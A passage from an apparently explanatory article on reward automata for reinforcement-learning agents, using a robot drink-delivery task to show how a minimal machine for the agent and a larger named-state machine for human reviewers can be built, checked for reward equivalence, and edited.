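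Sentences are the easiest to produce. A program can turn each table cell into a statement such as "If the robot is carrying a drink and enters the office, it earns 1 and the task is done." The merged machine takes nine sentences and the separate one takes twelve. A language model could write a shorter summary, but it might leave out a case, so someone would need to translate the summary back into a machine and compare it with the original. Plain English does not guarantee understanding either, since people in the capture-the-flag experiment were no more accurate with it than with formulas.

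No study seems to have tested any of these translations on readers of reward automata. Such a test need not take long. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study of how well laypeople understood a structured language for asking about an agent's behaviour. The study took about half an hour, including about ten minutes of training.

### One machine for the agent and another for people

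The agent and its reviewers can use different machines. A learner could find a minimal machine for the agent, and a program could then build a larger one for people, with the same rewards and a named state for each subtask. The learner would not have to search for the larger machine, and the agent wouldn't need extra tables of action values.

For the drink task, the construction has three steps:

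1. Write a small automaton that remembers what readers care about, such as which drink the robot picked up first.
2. Run it alongside the minimal machine, and make a state for every combination that can occur. This gives five states, because "done" splits into "done after coffee" and "done after tea".
3. Name the states, giving both "done" states the same name, and merge only states that share a name and have the same future rewards and names. This leaves the familiar four.

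Before anyone relies on the larger machine, a program should check that it gives the same rewards as the smaller one. The program starts both machines together, follows every event from every pair of states it reaches, and compares the rewards. The drink machines reach four pairs, so with three events there are only twelve comparisons. If the rewards differ, the program can return the sequence of events that led to the difference. For hierarchies, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call two machines equivalent if, for every trace, both accept it, both reject it, or both do neither. That is enough when only success earns a reward, but in other tasks the check must also compare the reward values.

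Both machines must also use the same labelling function, and a separate check has to confirm that each state's name matches the robot's history.

Passing these checks doesn't make the reward correct. If the agent's machine wrongly merges "start" with "done", the readers' machine will have the same fault, but it could make the fault easier to find. With a separate state named "has delivered a drink", the table would show that another coffee leads back to "carrying", and so to a second reward.

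The first step of the construction still needs information that the rewards don't provide. A machine that split "carrying" by the door the robot used would pass the equivalence check, and so would one that split it by drink. Someone has to choose between such splits, perhaps by asking readers or by testing several versions on them.

People should edit the readers' machine, and a program should then minimise the result for the agent. If the building's owner halves the reward for tea, the two carrying states will no longer be equivalent, so the agent's new machine will also have four states.
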